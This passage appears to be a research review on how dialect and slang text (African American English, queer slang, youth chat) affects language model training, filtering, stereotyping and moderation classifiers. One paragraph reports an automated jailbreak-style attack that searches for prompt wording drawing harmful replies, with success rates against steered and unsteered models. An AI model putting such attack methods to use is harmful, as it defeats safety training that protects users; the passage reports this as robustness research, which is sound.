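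If a developer used the GPT-3 filter to keep only the top-scoring 10% of pages, it would keep 38% of pages by self-described correspondents and 37% of those by game developers. If the developer instead dropped the lowest-scoring 10%, the filter would remove 33% of home inspectors' pages and 24% of estate agents' pages. Across the quality filters that use a trained model, pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored lower. The link was small but significant, and in the same direction as the result for schools.

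The filters removed more of the organisations' pages than of the individuals', partly because the organisations' pages were shorter and more repetitive. Lucy and colleagues had predicted the opposite, since organisations can pay editors. A personal page can therefore score higher than a shop's list of products, even though a first-person article scores below a third-person one on the same topic.

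*QuRating* (2024) applied the same test to a program trained to rate texts as a language model would. Its developers selected 10% of the pages, with some randomness, so a group unaffected by the ratings would keep 10% of its pages. Selection by educational value kept 18% of pathologists' pages and 17% of classroom teachers', but 6% of bands' and 7% of DJs'. Selection by writing style kept 8% of YouTubers' pages, which the developers saw as a possible bias against "internet" language. This is the closest evidence on how current methods treat subcultures, although a DJ's page may score low because it lists events rather than because of its slang.

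The imbalance was slightly smaller than with the older filters, but it became much larger when the developers simply took the highest-rated pages. Filters with a fixed cut-off, such as FineWeb-Edu's, work more like taking the highest-rated pages.

Nobody appears to have run an educational filter on student newspapers. The rebuilt GPT-3 filter and the FineWeb-Edu filter are public, so the test would be easy to run once someone collected the articles again.

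## Proposals for changing the training text, and what speakers want

Loosening a quality filter lets more kinds of writing into a corpus but doesn't determine how much of each kind a model should learn from. Grieve and Søgaard have each proposed an answer. Speakers of neglected varieties also have views, mostly about what a model writes back to them.

### Balancing the corpus

Most developers train models on whatever text is easiest to get. Grieve and colleagues propose first naming the variety of language a model should cover, such as American English of the 2020s. Developers would then identify the dialects and registers that make up that variety, collect text from each, and repeat the process as the language changes.

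Grieve and colleagues also think that developers credit corpus size with gains that come from diversity. A bigger corpus usually contains more varieties of language, so a study that only enlarges the corpus cannot separate the two effects. They hypothesize that extra text keeps improving a model as long as it adds new varieties. A direct test would train several models on corpora of equal size but different mixtures of varieties, which they did not do.

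"Balance" also needs a reference point, such as a dialect's share of speakers or its share of written text. The first is much larger for African American English (AAE), so one target could be many times the other. Grieve and colleagues define a variety as a population of texts, which suggests matching the share of writing. But they also want corpora to represent dialects "equitably", which suggests something closer to the share of speakers.

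They add a warning that applies to anyone collecting youth or subcultural text from a single website. Abuse or advertising may dominate the posts, and some members of the community may hardly post at all. Training a model further on such a sample could worsen its bias.

### Giving some text more weight

Søgaard, who wants training algorithms to favour text from a more balanced population, told the University of Copenhagen that "feeding machines with more data won't do". He did not describe an algorithm, but the simplest version multiplies the loss on each text by a weight:

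weight = the group's target share / the group's actual share

Suppose group A wrote 90% of a corpus and group B wrote 10%. In a certain context, A's members use a particular slang word 10% of the time and B's members use it 80% of the time. If the model cannot tell the groups apart, it has to give the word a single probability, and ordinary training leads to the average over the corpus:

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.17

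If the target is an equal split, A's texts get a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and B's get 0.5/0.1, or 5. The probability becomes:

0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.45

The table shows the average cost in bits of predicting whether the word appears.

| | Ordinary training | Weighted training |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| Group B | 2.10 | 1.09 |
| Gap between the groups | 1.60 | 0.20 |
| Average over the original corpus | 0.66 | 0.91 |

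Weighting lowers group B's loss by one bit and raises group A's by 0.4 bits. The average loss rises because A wrote most of the corpus, so a developer who looks only at the average would not choose the weights. A real model can avoid much of this tradeoff because the surrounding words often reveal which variety a text is in. A large network can learn that the word is rare in one variety and common in the other, and extra weight for B then raises A's loss only a little.

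The two proposals are more similar than they sound. Giving a text a weight of 5 has much the same effect as showing it to the model five times, and Grieve and colleagues also favour extra weight for disadvantaged groups. They would even use weighting to promote a worldview that society wants to encourage, though they leave open who would choose it.

Giving existing documents more weight adds no new words or constructions to the training text. African American English (AAE) makes up about 0.07% of the documents in C4, so reaching 1% by weighting alone would mean counting each AAE document about 14 times as much as any other. The song lyrics and the imitations of AAE among these documents would get the same extra weight.

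Weighting by group also requires knowing who wrote what. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, proposed a method that avoids this, called distributionally robust optimisation. Instead of the average loss on the data, it minimises the highest average loss over all reweighted versions of the data that lie within a set distance of the original. In effect, training gives more weight to whatever the model currently predicts badly. If the smallest group supplies a share α of the data, the distance needed to protect it is:

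r = (1/α − 1)²

The value of r is 81 for a group that supplies 10% of the data and 9,801 for one that supplies 1%, so the method has to guard against far more extreme reweightings for the smaller group.

Hashimoto and colleagues worried that small gaps can grow. In one simulation, two groups start with 1,000 users each and equally good service. Users leave in proportion to the errors they encounter, and the developer retrains the model on data from those who stay. By chance one group gets slightly more errors, so it shrinks, and the next model fits it less well. After 500 rounds, almost none of the data comes from that group.

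They also compared ordinary and robust training on a tool that suggests the next word, with users recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. For the AAE group, robust training raised average satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and retention, the share of users who stay, from 0.7 to 0.85. These results are encouraging, but the models of 2018 were much smaller than today's. On web text, the method could also give extra weight to junk, since a model predicts keyword lists and broken code badly too. The guarantee for each group is tightest when losses differ more between groups than within them. Language may not meet that condition, since people within a single group differed widely in the 2021 sentence-completion data.

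Equal accuracy may not be the right goal. According to *Measuring justice in machine learning* (2020), which also uses a word-suggestion tool as its example, predictive accuracy is only a means to a good messaging experience. A model might predict two groups' words equally well and still serve one of them worse.

Closing the performance gap does not necessarily reduce stereotyping either. Van Zee's thesis, *NLP Across Social Groups* (2024), reports a test made with Cabello and Søgaard. They measured how strongly language models associate "he" and "she" with different occupations, and compared this with the performance gap between men and women on the 2021 sentences. The two scores were uncorrelated, though the test covers only gender.

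### Speakers as curators

Even when training text is balanced or weighted, someone must decide which texts are good examples of a variety. Deas and colleagues want AAE speakers to take part in that decision. They consider this most urgent for models used in medicine and law, where AAE speakers already face worse treatment. They would also add AAE to the tests developers use to compare models, because developers choose training text partly by its effect on test scores, and tests without AAE give them no reason to keep AAE text.

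This could be hard, since Deas and colleagues' three annotators hardly agreed on which texts were appropriate for a model to produce. They took the disagreement as a reason to involve more speakers, but any panel will also need a way to settle such disputes.

Project Elevate Black Voices goes further by putting a Black institution in charge of the data. Google and Howard University, a historically Black university in Washington, D.C., launched the project to improve speech recognition for AAE speakers (Heldreth, 2023, *A partnership with Howard University to improve speech technology for Black voices*). They released the data in June 2025 (Black America Web, 2025).

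The team held events in several cities, where local Black panellists discussed culture, technology and AI, and people could ask about data privacy. At the end, the team invited the audience to record themselves over three weeks. The recordings total 600 hours of speech from 32 states, according to Howard University. Howard University's *A Tool for All* describes how the team paid the participants, sent them newsletters and wrote guidelines for institutions that use the recordings.

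Howard, a historically Black university, owns the dataset and decides who may license it. At first only researchers at historically Black colleges and universities could get it. Howard said it would consider others later, giving priority to those who share the project's values. Google, which helped create the dataset, may also use it to improve its own products.

Such a project can supply good text, but little by pretraining standards. At 150 words a minute, 600 hours of speech would come to about 5.4 million words, which is better suited to continued pretraining.

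Institutions can own a dataset and still share it openly. For *WAXAL* (2026), a corpus of African speech collected between 2021 and 2024, partners such as Makerere University and the University of Ghana led the collection, kept full ownership of the data, and committed to making it openly available. Open access lets any developer improve a model for these speakers, but the owners give up the control over uses that Howard kept. *The Esethu Framework* (2025), on datasets for languages with few resources, refers to an African-centred licence that would benefit the people who create the data.

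These projects are still exceptions. *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* (2025), a review of speech recognition research, reports that community consent and shared governance remain underdeveloped and that few researchers ask the community to check a system after training.

### Consent, and the posts of under-18s

Adding a community's writing without its consent can harm the people it is meant to help. Deas and colleagues warn that it may increase risks to privacy and spread false ideas about how AAE speakers talk. Giving this writing heavy weight in training would add to the privacy risk, because a model is more likely to memorise text it sees many times.

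Howard asked people before recording them, whereas technology companies more often use public posts unless the writer objects. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced in *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) that it would train its models on public posts and comments by adults in the European Union, and on people's conversations with its chatbot. One stated reason was to cover "dialects and colloquialisms". People can fill in a form to object. Meta excludes private messages unless someone in the chat shares them with its AI, a qualification the company added in March 2026.

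Meta had paused its European plans in June 2024 after Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked for a delay (Cyprus Mail, 2025). In its *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025), the commission said two years of talks with technology companies about adults' personal data had led to extra safeguards. Meta said it could still process information about people who opt out if they appear in a public image or another user mentions them (Fortune, 2025).

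Meta does not train on public data from the accounts of people under 18 in the EU, which limits any attempt to build a youth corpus from its platforms. Slang coined by 15-year-olds would enter the corpus mainly through adults who had picked it up, perhaps late or as a joke. Some teenagers' own words could still get in when an adult quotes them or when a teenager has registered with a false age. Meta says it also trains on public content in other regions, but its announcement gives no rule for under-18s there.

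A developer could instead recruit teenagers and ask them and their parents for consent. Such a collection would probably be small, and teenagers may write differently if they know a company will read their messages.

### Understanding a variety and producing it

Pretraining teaches a model to understand a language variety and to write in it at the same time, because the network uses the same weights for both. Later training and the developer's instructions then largely determine which variety appears in the replies. A model's ability to understand a variety can differ from its ability to write in it, as De Timmerman's tests on AAE conversations showed.

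Deas and colleagues argue that AAE speakers need models to understand them, but not necessarily to answer in AAE. According to researchers at Howard University, Black users have learned to change their voices so that devices will understand them, which makes natural AAE scarce in speech data.

Text that a model generates in a group's language variety may mock the people who speak it. In 2022 Capitol Records briefly signed FN Meka, an animated rapper with AI-generated lyrics, and critics attacked the character for stereotyping Black people. Lucretia Williams, who led the Elevate Black Voices project, opens a book chapter on AI and communities with this case, according to Howard University.

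Basoah, Chechelnitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Not Like Us, Hunty*, tested how people react when a model uses their own variety of English. They recruited 498 Black Americans who use AAE and 487 LGBTQ+ people who use queer slang, all adults in the United States. Each person watched two short videos and answered hard questions about details, such as the colour of someone's watch. An AI assistant suggested answers in Standard American English (SAE) for one video and in the person's own variety for the other. The researchers counted how often participants accepted a suggestion instead of working out the answer themselves.

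The table gives the differences as Cohen's d.

| Measure | AAE speakers | Queer slang speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting suggestions | SAE higher (0.12) | No significant difference |
| Trust | SAE higher (0.19) | No significant difference |
| Satisfaction | SAE higher (0.20) | No significant difference |
| Frustration | SAE lower (0.21) | SAE lower (0.25) |
| Sense of a social presence | No significant difference | Queer slang higher (0.23) |
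| Preferred assistant | SAE (0.44) | No significant difference |

According to the abstract, both groups relied more on the SAE assistant, but for queer slang speakers the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). The researchers tagged 32% of queer slang speakers' comments about the slang-using assistant as showing positive emotion, compared with 4% of AAE speakers' comments about the AAE-using assistant. One person enjoyed "being called diva". Others in both groups called the imitation forced or disrespectful, and one AAE speaker especially disliked the idea if the programmers were not Black.

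Some of this discomfort may come from how Basoah and colleagues made the assistants. GPT-4 wrote the phrases, and for queer slang it imitated celebrities such as the drag performer RuPaul, which exaggerated the slang somewhat. One participant objected that even people who use the slang "don't talk like that constantly". The suggestions were single stock phrases that left out the answer, which isolates the effect of style but is unlike a normal conversation. The statistics also cover only people who noticed that the assistant was using their variety, apparently about 400 in each group.

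Basoah and colleagues offer another possible reason, which better training text would not address. A sociolect signals membership in a group, and a program cannot be a member, so AAE speakers may see even a fluent imitation as appropriation. They suggest that queer slang provokes less resistance partly because people usually learn it later in life, whereas many AAE speakers grow up with AAE at home.

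In *Finding A Voice*, Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025) took 100 ten-turn dialogues from settings such as healthcare, education and customer service, and had three models rewrite the chatbot's turns in light, medium and heavy AAE. Twelve university students who had grown up with AAE and often used it rated these nine versions and an SAE version on five-point scales. The SAE version scored best on every characteristic, and its lead was largest on trustworthiness and suitability for the role. Ratings generally fell as the AAE got heavier.

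The heavy versions differed from the others mainly in respelling words to suggest pronunciation, averaging more than three such changes per turn. Finch and colleagues think these respellings made the heavy versions seem exaggerated and offensive. Some raters also noticed that most of the models sounded like young men, although the instructions specified a middle-aged African American woman.

The result changed when the chatbot spoke aloud. Eight raters, some of whom had also rated the text, preferred an African American voice to a Standard American one. The best combination was an African American voice with SAE wording, though the accent made the synthetic speech slightly less clear. The gains were modest, and both groups of raters were small and from one university. They judged finished dialogues instead of chatting with the bots themselves.

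Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025), in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, asked 104 Black Americans aged 25 to 64 what they wanted from a language model in seven situations, without showing them a particular chatbot. Most wanted the model either to use SAE or to let them switch between SAE and AAE. They favoured SAE for completing emails, but for text messages they were more willing to let a model detect and match their own variety. This fits the two experiments, in which the chatbots used AAE unasked, often in formal or task-based settings.

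Sandoval and colleagues also had 228 Black Americans judge text that continued real interviews and tweets, without telling them whether a person or a model had written it. The scale ran from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). When asked whether the text contained AAE features, they gave GPT-4o-mini's continuations of interviews an average of 1.18 and the interviewees' own words 0.18. They judged most of the models' AAE text no more mocking than the human text. The exception was Llama 3's continuations of tweets, which scored 0.14 for mockery, while the original tweets scored −0.79.

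The researchers conclude that models can write credible AAE, and that the benefits of offering it outweigh the risks if developers add safeguards. But a model that uses AAE features much more heavily than speakers do is a mild caricature, and the researchers concede that some speakers may find it excessive. Adding more everyday AAE to the training text might correct this if the model has learned too much from lyrics and imitations. None of the three studies changed the training text, so they cannot show whether it would.

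All three also recruited only adults, so they give no evidence of what teenagers would want. A developer who adds a group's text to help a model understand that group's variety should check how accurately the model interprets the variety and how often the model then uses it unprompted.

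## Queer slang: a small model trained further on a community's own text

In *SLAyiNG*, Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues (2025) collected sentences that contain queer slang, the informal vocabulary of LGBTQ+ communities. They trained a small language model further on these sentences and measured the effect. The results below come from the revised version of the paper.

### How 197,958 sentences became 3,405

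Veloso and colleagues took 695 slang terms and 90 variants from Wiktionary and three specialist glossaries and databases. They searched for sentences of 4 to 30 words that contained one of the terms. They found 114,596 in Reddit forums on queer subjects, 70,185 in podcasts about society and culture, and 13,177 in the subtitles of films and television programmes with queer themes.

Most of these sentences were useless, because many of the terms also have an ordinary meaning. In queer slang, to "read" someone can mean to point out their flaws in a playful or insulting way, but a search for the word also finds sentences about reading books. Veloso and colleagues used GPT-5 Mini to check whether the slang definition fitted each sentence. Its F1 score was 0.78 on sentences the researchers had labelled.

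The researchers labelled by hand 5,973 of the sentences that GPT-5 Mini had accepted. They judged whether the definition fitted, whether the sentence was harmful, and whether its author seemed to belong to the group that the term names. They published the 3,405 sentences in which the definition fitted and nothing was harmful, covering more than 500 terms. Another 121 sentences, which might be harmful but seemed to come from members of the group, are available only on request.

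One researcher labelled 5,748 of the 5,973 sentences alone, so the outside check by 33 volunteers matters. Each volunteer labelled 20 sentences, and together they covered about 12% of the collection, or roughly 430 sentences. Of these, 86 came from the small private set, so the volunteers saw only about one in ten of the published sentences.

The volunteers mostly agreed with the main annotator on meaning (0.79) and harm (0.66), on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement on whether the author belonged to the group was only 0.22. Veloso and colleagues did not use that last label to select the public sentences, so they included harmless sentences regardless of who wrote them. They describe the collection as in-group language, but their evidence is mainly that most of the sentences come from queer forums, and screenwriters wrote the subtitles. They explain how they anonymised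 the Reddit posts, but not whether they asked the people who wrote them for permission.

### A test for stereotypes

To measure stereotyping, Veloso and colleagues used a test by Felkner, Jang and colleagues (2023), in *WinoQueer*. Felkner and colleagues asked 295 LGBTQ+ adults which stereotypes had harmed them and turned the answers into 45,540 pairs of sentences. One pair is "LGBTQ people are sinful" and "Heterosexual people are sinful". The test compares how likely a model finds the words that the two sentences share. For a model that predicts the next word, the score of a sentence is:

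score = sum of log P(shared word | all the words before it)

Suppose a model gives "sinful" a probability of 0.2% after "LGBTQ people are" and 0.1% after "Heterosexual people are", and gives the other shared words the same probabilities in both sentences. The sentence about LGBTQ people then has the higher score, so the pair counts as stereotyping. Probabilities of 0.11% and 0.10% would count just as much, because the test records only which sentence is more likely.

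The final score is the percentage of pairs in which the model prefers the sentence about queer people, so the ideal is 50, meaning no overall preference. Felkner and colleagues tested 20 models, the largest with 7.1 billion weights. All scored above 50, with an average of 66.5, so the models attached the stereotypes to queer people about twice as often as to straight or cisgender people. Larger models did not score reliably better or worse.

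### Better fit, more stereotyping

Veloso and colleagues first compared 25 existing models, each with a billion weights, that were pretrained on different mixtures of text. They measured each model's WinoQueer score and how well it predicted the slang sentences, in bits per byte. Models that predicted the slang better tended to stereotype more. Spearman's correlation, which compares the two rankings, was −0.34. It is negative because lower bits per byte means a better fit.

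The evidence for this link is weak. If the two measures were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would turn up about 9% of the time (p = 0.09), and the 95% interval includes zero (−0.67 to 0.07). Some of the 25 mixtures draw on the same sources, so they are not independent. The result does count against the opposite assumption, that a model that predicts a group's slang well will also treat the group well.

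Veloso and colleagues suspect that the cause is who writes about queer people on the web. A corpus with more queer slang would also contain more hostile text using it and more text by outsiders describing queer life. A model could learn the slang and the stereotypes from the same pages. This would fit what Deas and colleagues found in C4, where half of the texts with features of African American English (AAE) did not seem to come from native speakers. But Veloso and colleagues did not check who wrote the queer-related text in the 25 mixtures.

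A more mundane explanation is also possible. A model trained on very little text about asexual people, for example, may have learned no firm associations with them, so its choices between paired sentences would be close to random and its score would be near 50. Any extra text on the subject, friendly or not, could then move the score.

### Training a model on the slang

To test their explanation, Veloso and colleagues continued pretraining OLMo 1B, an open model with about a billion weights, on the SLAyiNG sentences. They set aside a random fifth of the sentences for testing and made one training pass through the rest, about 2,700 sentences with at most 82,000 words in total. The run took less than two hours on one graphics processor.

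The model's average prediction loss on the slang sentences fell from 1.61 to 1.34 bits per byte. Veloso and colleagues report that the WinoQueer score also fell for all nine identity groups in the test.

They trained five versions of the model with different learning rates (how far each training step moves the weights) and reported the best one in the main text. The table shows all five. The last two columns are the WinoQueer scores for stereotypes about gay men and about asexual people.

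| Learning rate | Bits per byte | WinoQueer, overall | Gay men | Asexual people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 1.37 | 54.88 | 33.15 | 90.79 |
| 0.000003 | 1.43 | 53.60 | 21.64 | 90.48 |
| 0.000005 (chosen) | 1.34 | 50.99 | 22.59 | 86.14 |
| 0.00001 | 1.36 | 47.54 | 1.05 | 86.97 |
| 0.00002 | 1.39 | 36.69 | 1.22 | 80.04 |

All five versions predicted the slang better than the original model, by at least 0.18 bits per byte, so the gain does not depend on one lucky choice of setting. It is less clear whether the gain reflects knowledge of queer slang.

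The improvement presumably refers to the sentences that Veloso and colleagues set aside for testing, though their appendix does not state this. But they split the collection by sentence, not by term. With fewer than seven sentences per term on average, many test sentences must contain slang that the model had just seen in training, in a post from the same forum or an episode of the same podcast. The result therefore shows that the model learned to predict new sentences of the same kind, but not how it would handle terms outside the collection. Veloso and colleagues also picked the best version by its results on the slang sentences and on WinoQueer, the two measures they reported, which slightly inflates the published figures.

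The study included no comparison model trained on other text. The training sentences are short, informal and out of context, unlike most documents in a general corpus, so some of the 0.27 bits may come from the model learning this format. A developer could check by training a second copy on the same number of Reddit and podcast sentences without queer slang, then testing both copies on the slang sentences.

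Veloso and colleagues also report no test of general ability, so it is unclear whether the extra training made the model worse at other tasks. One pass over 2,700 sentences at a low learning rate may do little damage, but training on a narrow set of text can weaken a model's other skills.

Veloso and colleagues treat a lower score on WinoQueer, a test of stereotyping, as better, but Felkner and colleagues designed the test so that 50 is ideal. The chosen version is very close to that overall, at 50.99, but its scores for individual groups range from 22.59 for gay men to 87.59 for non-binary people. The score of 22.59 means that in more than three quarters of the pairs about gay men, the model assigned the stereotype a higher probability when the sentence was about a straight person. Versions trained at the two highest learning rates did so in about 99% of those pairs.

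That would be surprising in a model that had simply learned what gay men are like. The model may instead have learned a cruder pattern from a small collection of friendly text, for example that the word "gay" seldom appears next to an insult. Felkner and colleagues concede that the meaning of scores below 50 is "not well-defined".

### News about a community and tweets from it

Felkner and colleagues had already run a larger trial that bears on whether it matters who wrote the training text. They made two collections of about 4.1 million sentences each, one from American news articles and one from tweets, both about LGBTQ+ issues. They trained one copy of each of 16 models on the news and another on the tweets. They call this fine-tuning, but it was continued pretraining, because the models were still trained to predict text.

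| | Average WinoQueer score | Average distance from 50 | Models below 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before extra training | 66.5 | 16.5 | 0 of 16 |
| After training on news | 57.2 | 9.2 | 4 of 16 |
| After training on tweets | 49.5 | 7.5 | 8 of 16 |

The published falls are 10.28 points for news and 17.98 for tweets, but these include an error in the falls listed for OPT-350m, which do not match that model's scores. The averages in the table give falls of 9.3 and 17.0 points.

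Felkner and colleagues conclude that text written by members of the community works better than journalists' text about it. On average, models trained on tweets scored almost eight points better than those trained on news. But half of the models trained on tweets overshot the ideal score of 50. Measured by distance from 50, the advantage of tweets shrinks to less than two points, and tweets left the model closer to 50 than news did in only 10 of the 16 cases. Both kinds of text clearly helped, but it is less certain that tweets helped more.

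The two collections differ in more than authorship. Felkner and colleagues found the tweets through hashtags such as #transrightsarehumanrights and #DontSayGay, so supporters outside the community must have written some of them. Nearly all the tweets would be friendly, while a news article about a bill to restrict trans people's rights may quote the bill's backers. Tweets also differ from news in register. Separating the effect of authorship from those of attitude and register would take a third collection, made up of friendly tweets by outsiders.

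The benefits were uneven in both trials. Felkner and colleagues found that the extra text reduced general stereotypes about LGBTQ+ people the most, and did much less to reduce those about non-binary and asexual people. Training on news raised the stereotype score for asexual people. In Veloso and colleagues' chosen model, stereotype scores were again highest for non-binary and asexual people, at 87.59 and 86.14. A collection described only as "queer text" is likely to contain the most text about the largest groups. Felkner and colleagues suggest labelling the text by group and balancing it.

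### Whose slang the models predict worst

Veloso and colleagues also compared how well the same 25 models predicted slang from different communities. Every model was worse at predicting sentences with non-binary or drag slang than sentences with other queer slang. The models were also worse at predicting slang that the glossaries link to Black, African American or Latine communities than slang with no ethnic label, whichever mixture of text they had trained on. The two results overlap, since African American drag and trans communities coined many of the drag terms, including "shade" and "slay".

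These sentences are not matched pairs, so part of the difference could come from some sentences being harder to predict for other reasons. Some communities also have only a few dozen examples or fewer. To compare matched pairs across the whole collection, Veloso and colleagues made Standard American English (SAE) versions of the sentences and tested a family of models with 4 million to a billion weights. The models predicted the original sentences worse than the SAE versions. Larger models predicted every community's slang better, and the gap between non-binary slang and the rest narrowed.

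If a developer added queer text without accounting for these differences, Black and Latine speakers might again gain the least. Outsiders have also adopted much of their vocabulary as general queer or internet slang without crediting them, a complaint that better coverage would not resolve.

### Harmless sentences that classifiers flag

Websites use hate speech classifiers to remove posts, and developers use them to clean training text, so these classifiers affect queer slang in both places. People had judged every published SLAyiNG sentence harmless, so any flag is a false alarm. The classifier used to filter Dolma, the corpus behind OLMo, flagged 7.81% of the sentences. A version of HateBERT trained to recognise implied hate flagged 31.16%.

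Dolma's classifier raises fewer false alarms than HateBERT largely because it flags so few sentences of any kind, so its lower figure does not make it the better classifier. Veloso and colleagues also tested both on 790 sentences from their raw collection, half harmful and half harmless. Dolma's classifier caught only 29% of the harmful sentences, while HateBERT caught 80%.

Reclaimed slurs, insults that members of the insulted group now use among themselves, received the highest toxicity scores. But some terms that are not slurs scored just as high, including "throw shade" and "drag family". Veloso and colleagues suspect that the classifiers respond to the older insult inside "cunty", which in queer slang praises someone's style and femininity.

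Toxicity filters may not be the main reason models know so little queer slang. Veloso and colleagues scored the sentences for each term with Dolma's filters and compared the scores with how well a model trained on Dolma predicted the term. The model did worse on terms with low quality scores, but toxicity scores did not predict its performance. The researchers infer that quality filters may be keeping the slang out of the training data. But a sentence's quality score and the model's performance may both reflect how ordinary the sentence looks, in which case they would be linked even if the filter had removed nothing.

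Classifiers make more mistakes when a sentence contains a slur. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024) describes a test of five models on short posts that contain LGBTQ+ slurs. For posts written by members of the group the slur targets, no model's precision exceeded 0.4, so at least six in ten of the posts each model flagged as harmful were harmless. Telling the models that the author belonged to the group did not solve the problem. The researchers suggested adding more of the group's own language to the training data.

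Newer systems did no better in a later audit. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested four general models, including GPT-4o, and four systems built for moderation on 300 posts containing the n-word, the b-word or an anti-gay slur. Members of the groups concerned had labelled each post, and the majority label counted as correct. The systems' agreement with the majority (Cohen's kappa) ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is the level expected by chance. For the n-word, almost every system scored below zero.

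WildGuard, an open moderation model, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. Its developers built it to judge requests to chatbots, not social media posts like those in the audit, but Chance and Chang point out that platforms do reuse such systems this way. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so labeling every post "reclaimed" would be right about 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model beat that, and only after Chance and Chang added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the instructions.

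Definitions helped four of the systems and made two worse. Google's ShieldGemma gained the most, with its F1 score rising from 0.45 to 0.64, but it did so by becoming more lenient about all the posts. Its estimated probability of a violation fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones.

The people who labelled the audit's posts often disagreed, which limits how well any system could have scored. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) had reported this disagreement in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* when they built the collection. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure on which 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance, was 0.21 for the b-word, 0.15 for the anti-gay slur and 0.06 for the n-word. The systems also did best on the b-word and worst on the n-word. When a handful of people barely agree, their majority vote is close to arbitrary, and a system's low agreement with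 it proves little. Chance and Chang read the n-word result as a sign that moderation serves Black users worst. That may be true, but the labels for that word are the least reliable of the three. WildGuard's result doesn't depend on the finer judgements, because it flagged nearly everything.

Some of the disagreement comes from missing information. The same sentence may be affectionate from one writer and an attack from another, and a post seldom identifies its writer. Perspective API, an older toxicity scorer that Chance and colleagues tested, mostly came closer to the labellers' judgements when the labellers imagined that an outsider had written the post. More queer or Black text in pretraining could teach a model that friendly uses are common, but not who wrote a particular post. Chance and Chang expect similar trouble with youth slang, where meanings change faster than the systems that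 interpret them.

### Adding hostile text on purpose

SLAyiNG's sentences are harmless, but 4chan, an anonymous forum with its own slang, has a reputation for abuse. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added 4chan posts to pretraining to test whether exposing a model to more abusive text makes it easier to stop the model from producing abuse.

Their reasoning concerns how a network stores concepts. A network has fewer internal dimensions than it has things to represent, so the directions that stand for different concepts overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a concept as the largest overlap between its direction and any other:

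E(i) = the largest value of |v(i) · v(j)| over all other concepts j

Here v(i) is an arrow of length 1 that points in the concept's direction. An entanglement of 0 means the arrow is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means it lies along the same line as one of them. When two concepts are entangled, suppressing one also disturbs the other. In a very small network trained on artificial sequences, the entanglement of a rare kind of sequence fell as Li and colleagues added more examples of it. By analogy, abuse should be entangled with harmless concepts in a model that has seen little of it.

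They then trained versions of OLMo 1B from scratch, keeping the amount of C4 text fixed at about 20 billion tokens and adding 4chan text in steps of five percentage points, from 0% to 25%. They trained each version twice. To measure toxicity, they gave each model 3,000 ToxiGen prompts, many of them hostile to a minority, and had Perspective API rate the continuations from 0 to 100.

| Treatment after pretraining | Toxicity, C4 only | Toxicity, with 10% 4chan text |
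|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on good responses | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferred responses (DPO) | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained with 4chan text was more toxic than the C4-only model before treatment, but it was the less toxic of the two after every treatment. Steering finds the internal direction that separates toxic text from other text and pushes the model away from toxic text as it writes. With weak steering, the 4chan model's loss on ordinary web text was 2.65, close to the C4-only model's 2.63. Strong steering raised the loss to 3.23 in the 4chan model and 2.88 in the C4-only model. With ordinary fine-tuning, adding 4chan text improved the result by less than two points, so the benefit depends heavily on the method.

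Average accuracy on eight standard tests of general ability stayed at 51–52% whatever the share of 4chan text. The advantage under steering was greatest at a 10% share and shrank above that. Li and colleagues tested small models, so they warn developers to find the right share for their own.

Li and colleagues also ran an automated attack on 200 prompts. The attack searches for wording that draws harmful replies from a model. Without steering, it succeeded at least 80% of the time against both the C4-only model and the model with 10% 4chan text. With strong steering, it succeeded 46% of the time against the C4-only model and 38.5% of the time against the model with 4chan text.

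None of these tests measures whether 4chan text helps a model understand slang. Chance and colleagues also found that Perspective API's scores poorly matched community judgements of reclaimed slurs. A model could lower its toxicity score by avoiding the vocabulary of the groups it is supposed to treat better.

Li and colleagues listed the 50 vocabulary items closest to each model's toxicity direction. The list for the model trained only on C4 includes "Gay" and "rapper". The list for a model trained on both C4 and 4chan text has neither word, but it includes "Jew" and "Jews". Li and colleagues count more toxic words in the second list and take this as a sign that the second model understands toxicity better. Most items in both lists are meaningless fragments, so the lists are weak evidence of which stereotypes each model learned. Still, if a toxicity direction lies close to a group's name,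 steering the model away from abuse could also steer it away from mentioning that group.

*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) reports the effects of removing text instead of adding it, using a small corpus in which 3.39% of sentences were toxic or hateful. Removing those sentences before pretraining significantly reduced the models' bias and slightly harmed their performance. Removing the same number of harmless sentences harmed performance as much but did not reduce bias to the same degree, so the smaller corpus alone does not explain the drop in bias. When a larger language model rewrote the toxic sentences politely, performance rose slightly but bias fell surprisingly little, perhaps because the rewriting introduced that model's own biases.

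The two experiments are compatible, since in both, hostile text made the model worse before any steering or preference training. Including such text may help developers who can apply those methods, but people who use the raw model get only more abusive output.

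## Slang and youth chat: what models understand, and a classifier retrained on it

Veloso and colleagues found queer slang by searching for terms already listed in glossaries. Young people's slang is harder to collect this way because a term can spread, change meaning and fall out of use before anyone adds it to a glossary. A developer who wants to add youth text also needs to know how much slang models already understand.

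### Choosing a slang term and producing one

A model may recognise a slang term in a list of options but rarely produce it. In *Far Out*, Dilsiz, Srirag and Joshi (2026) measured this difference with 377 slang terms, 313 Australian and 64 Indian. They took example sentences from Urban Dictionary, a website where users write the entries, and one native speaker of each variety removed the incorrect or irrelevant ones. They also had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write four new scenes for each term.

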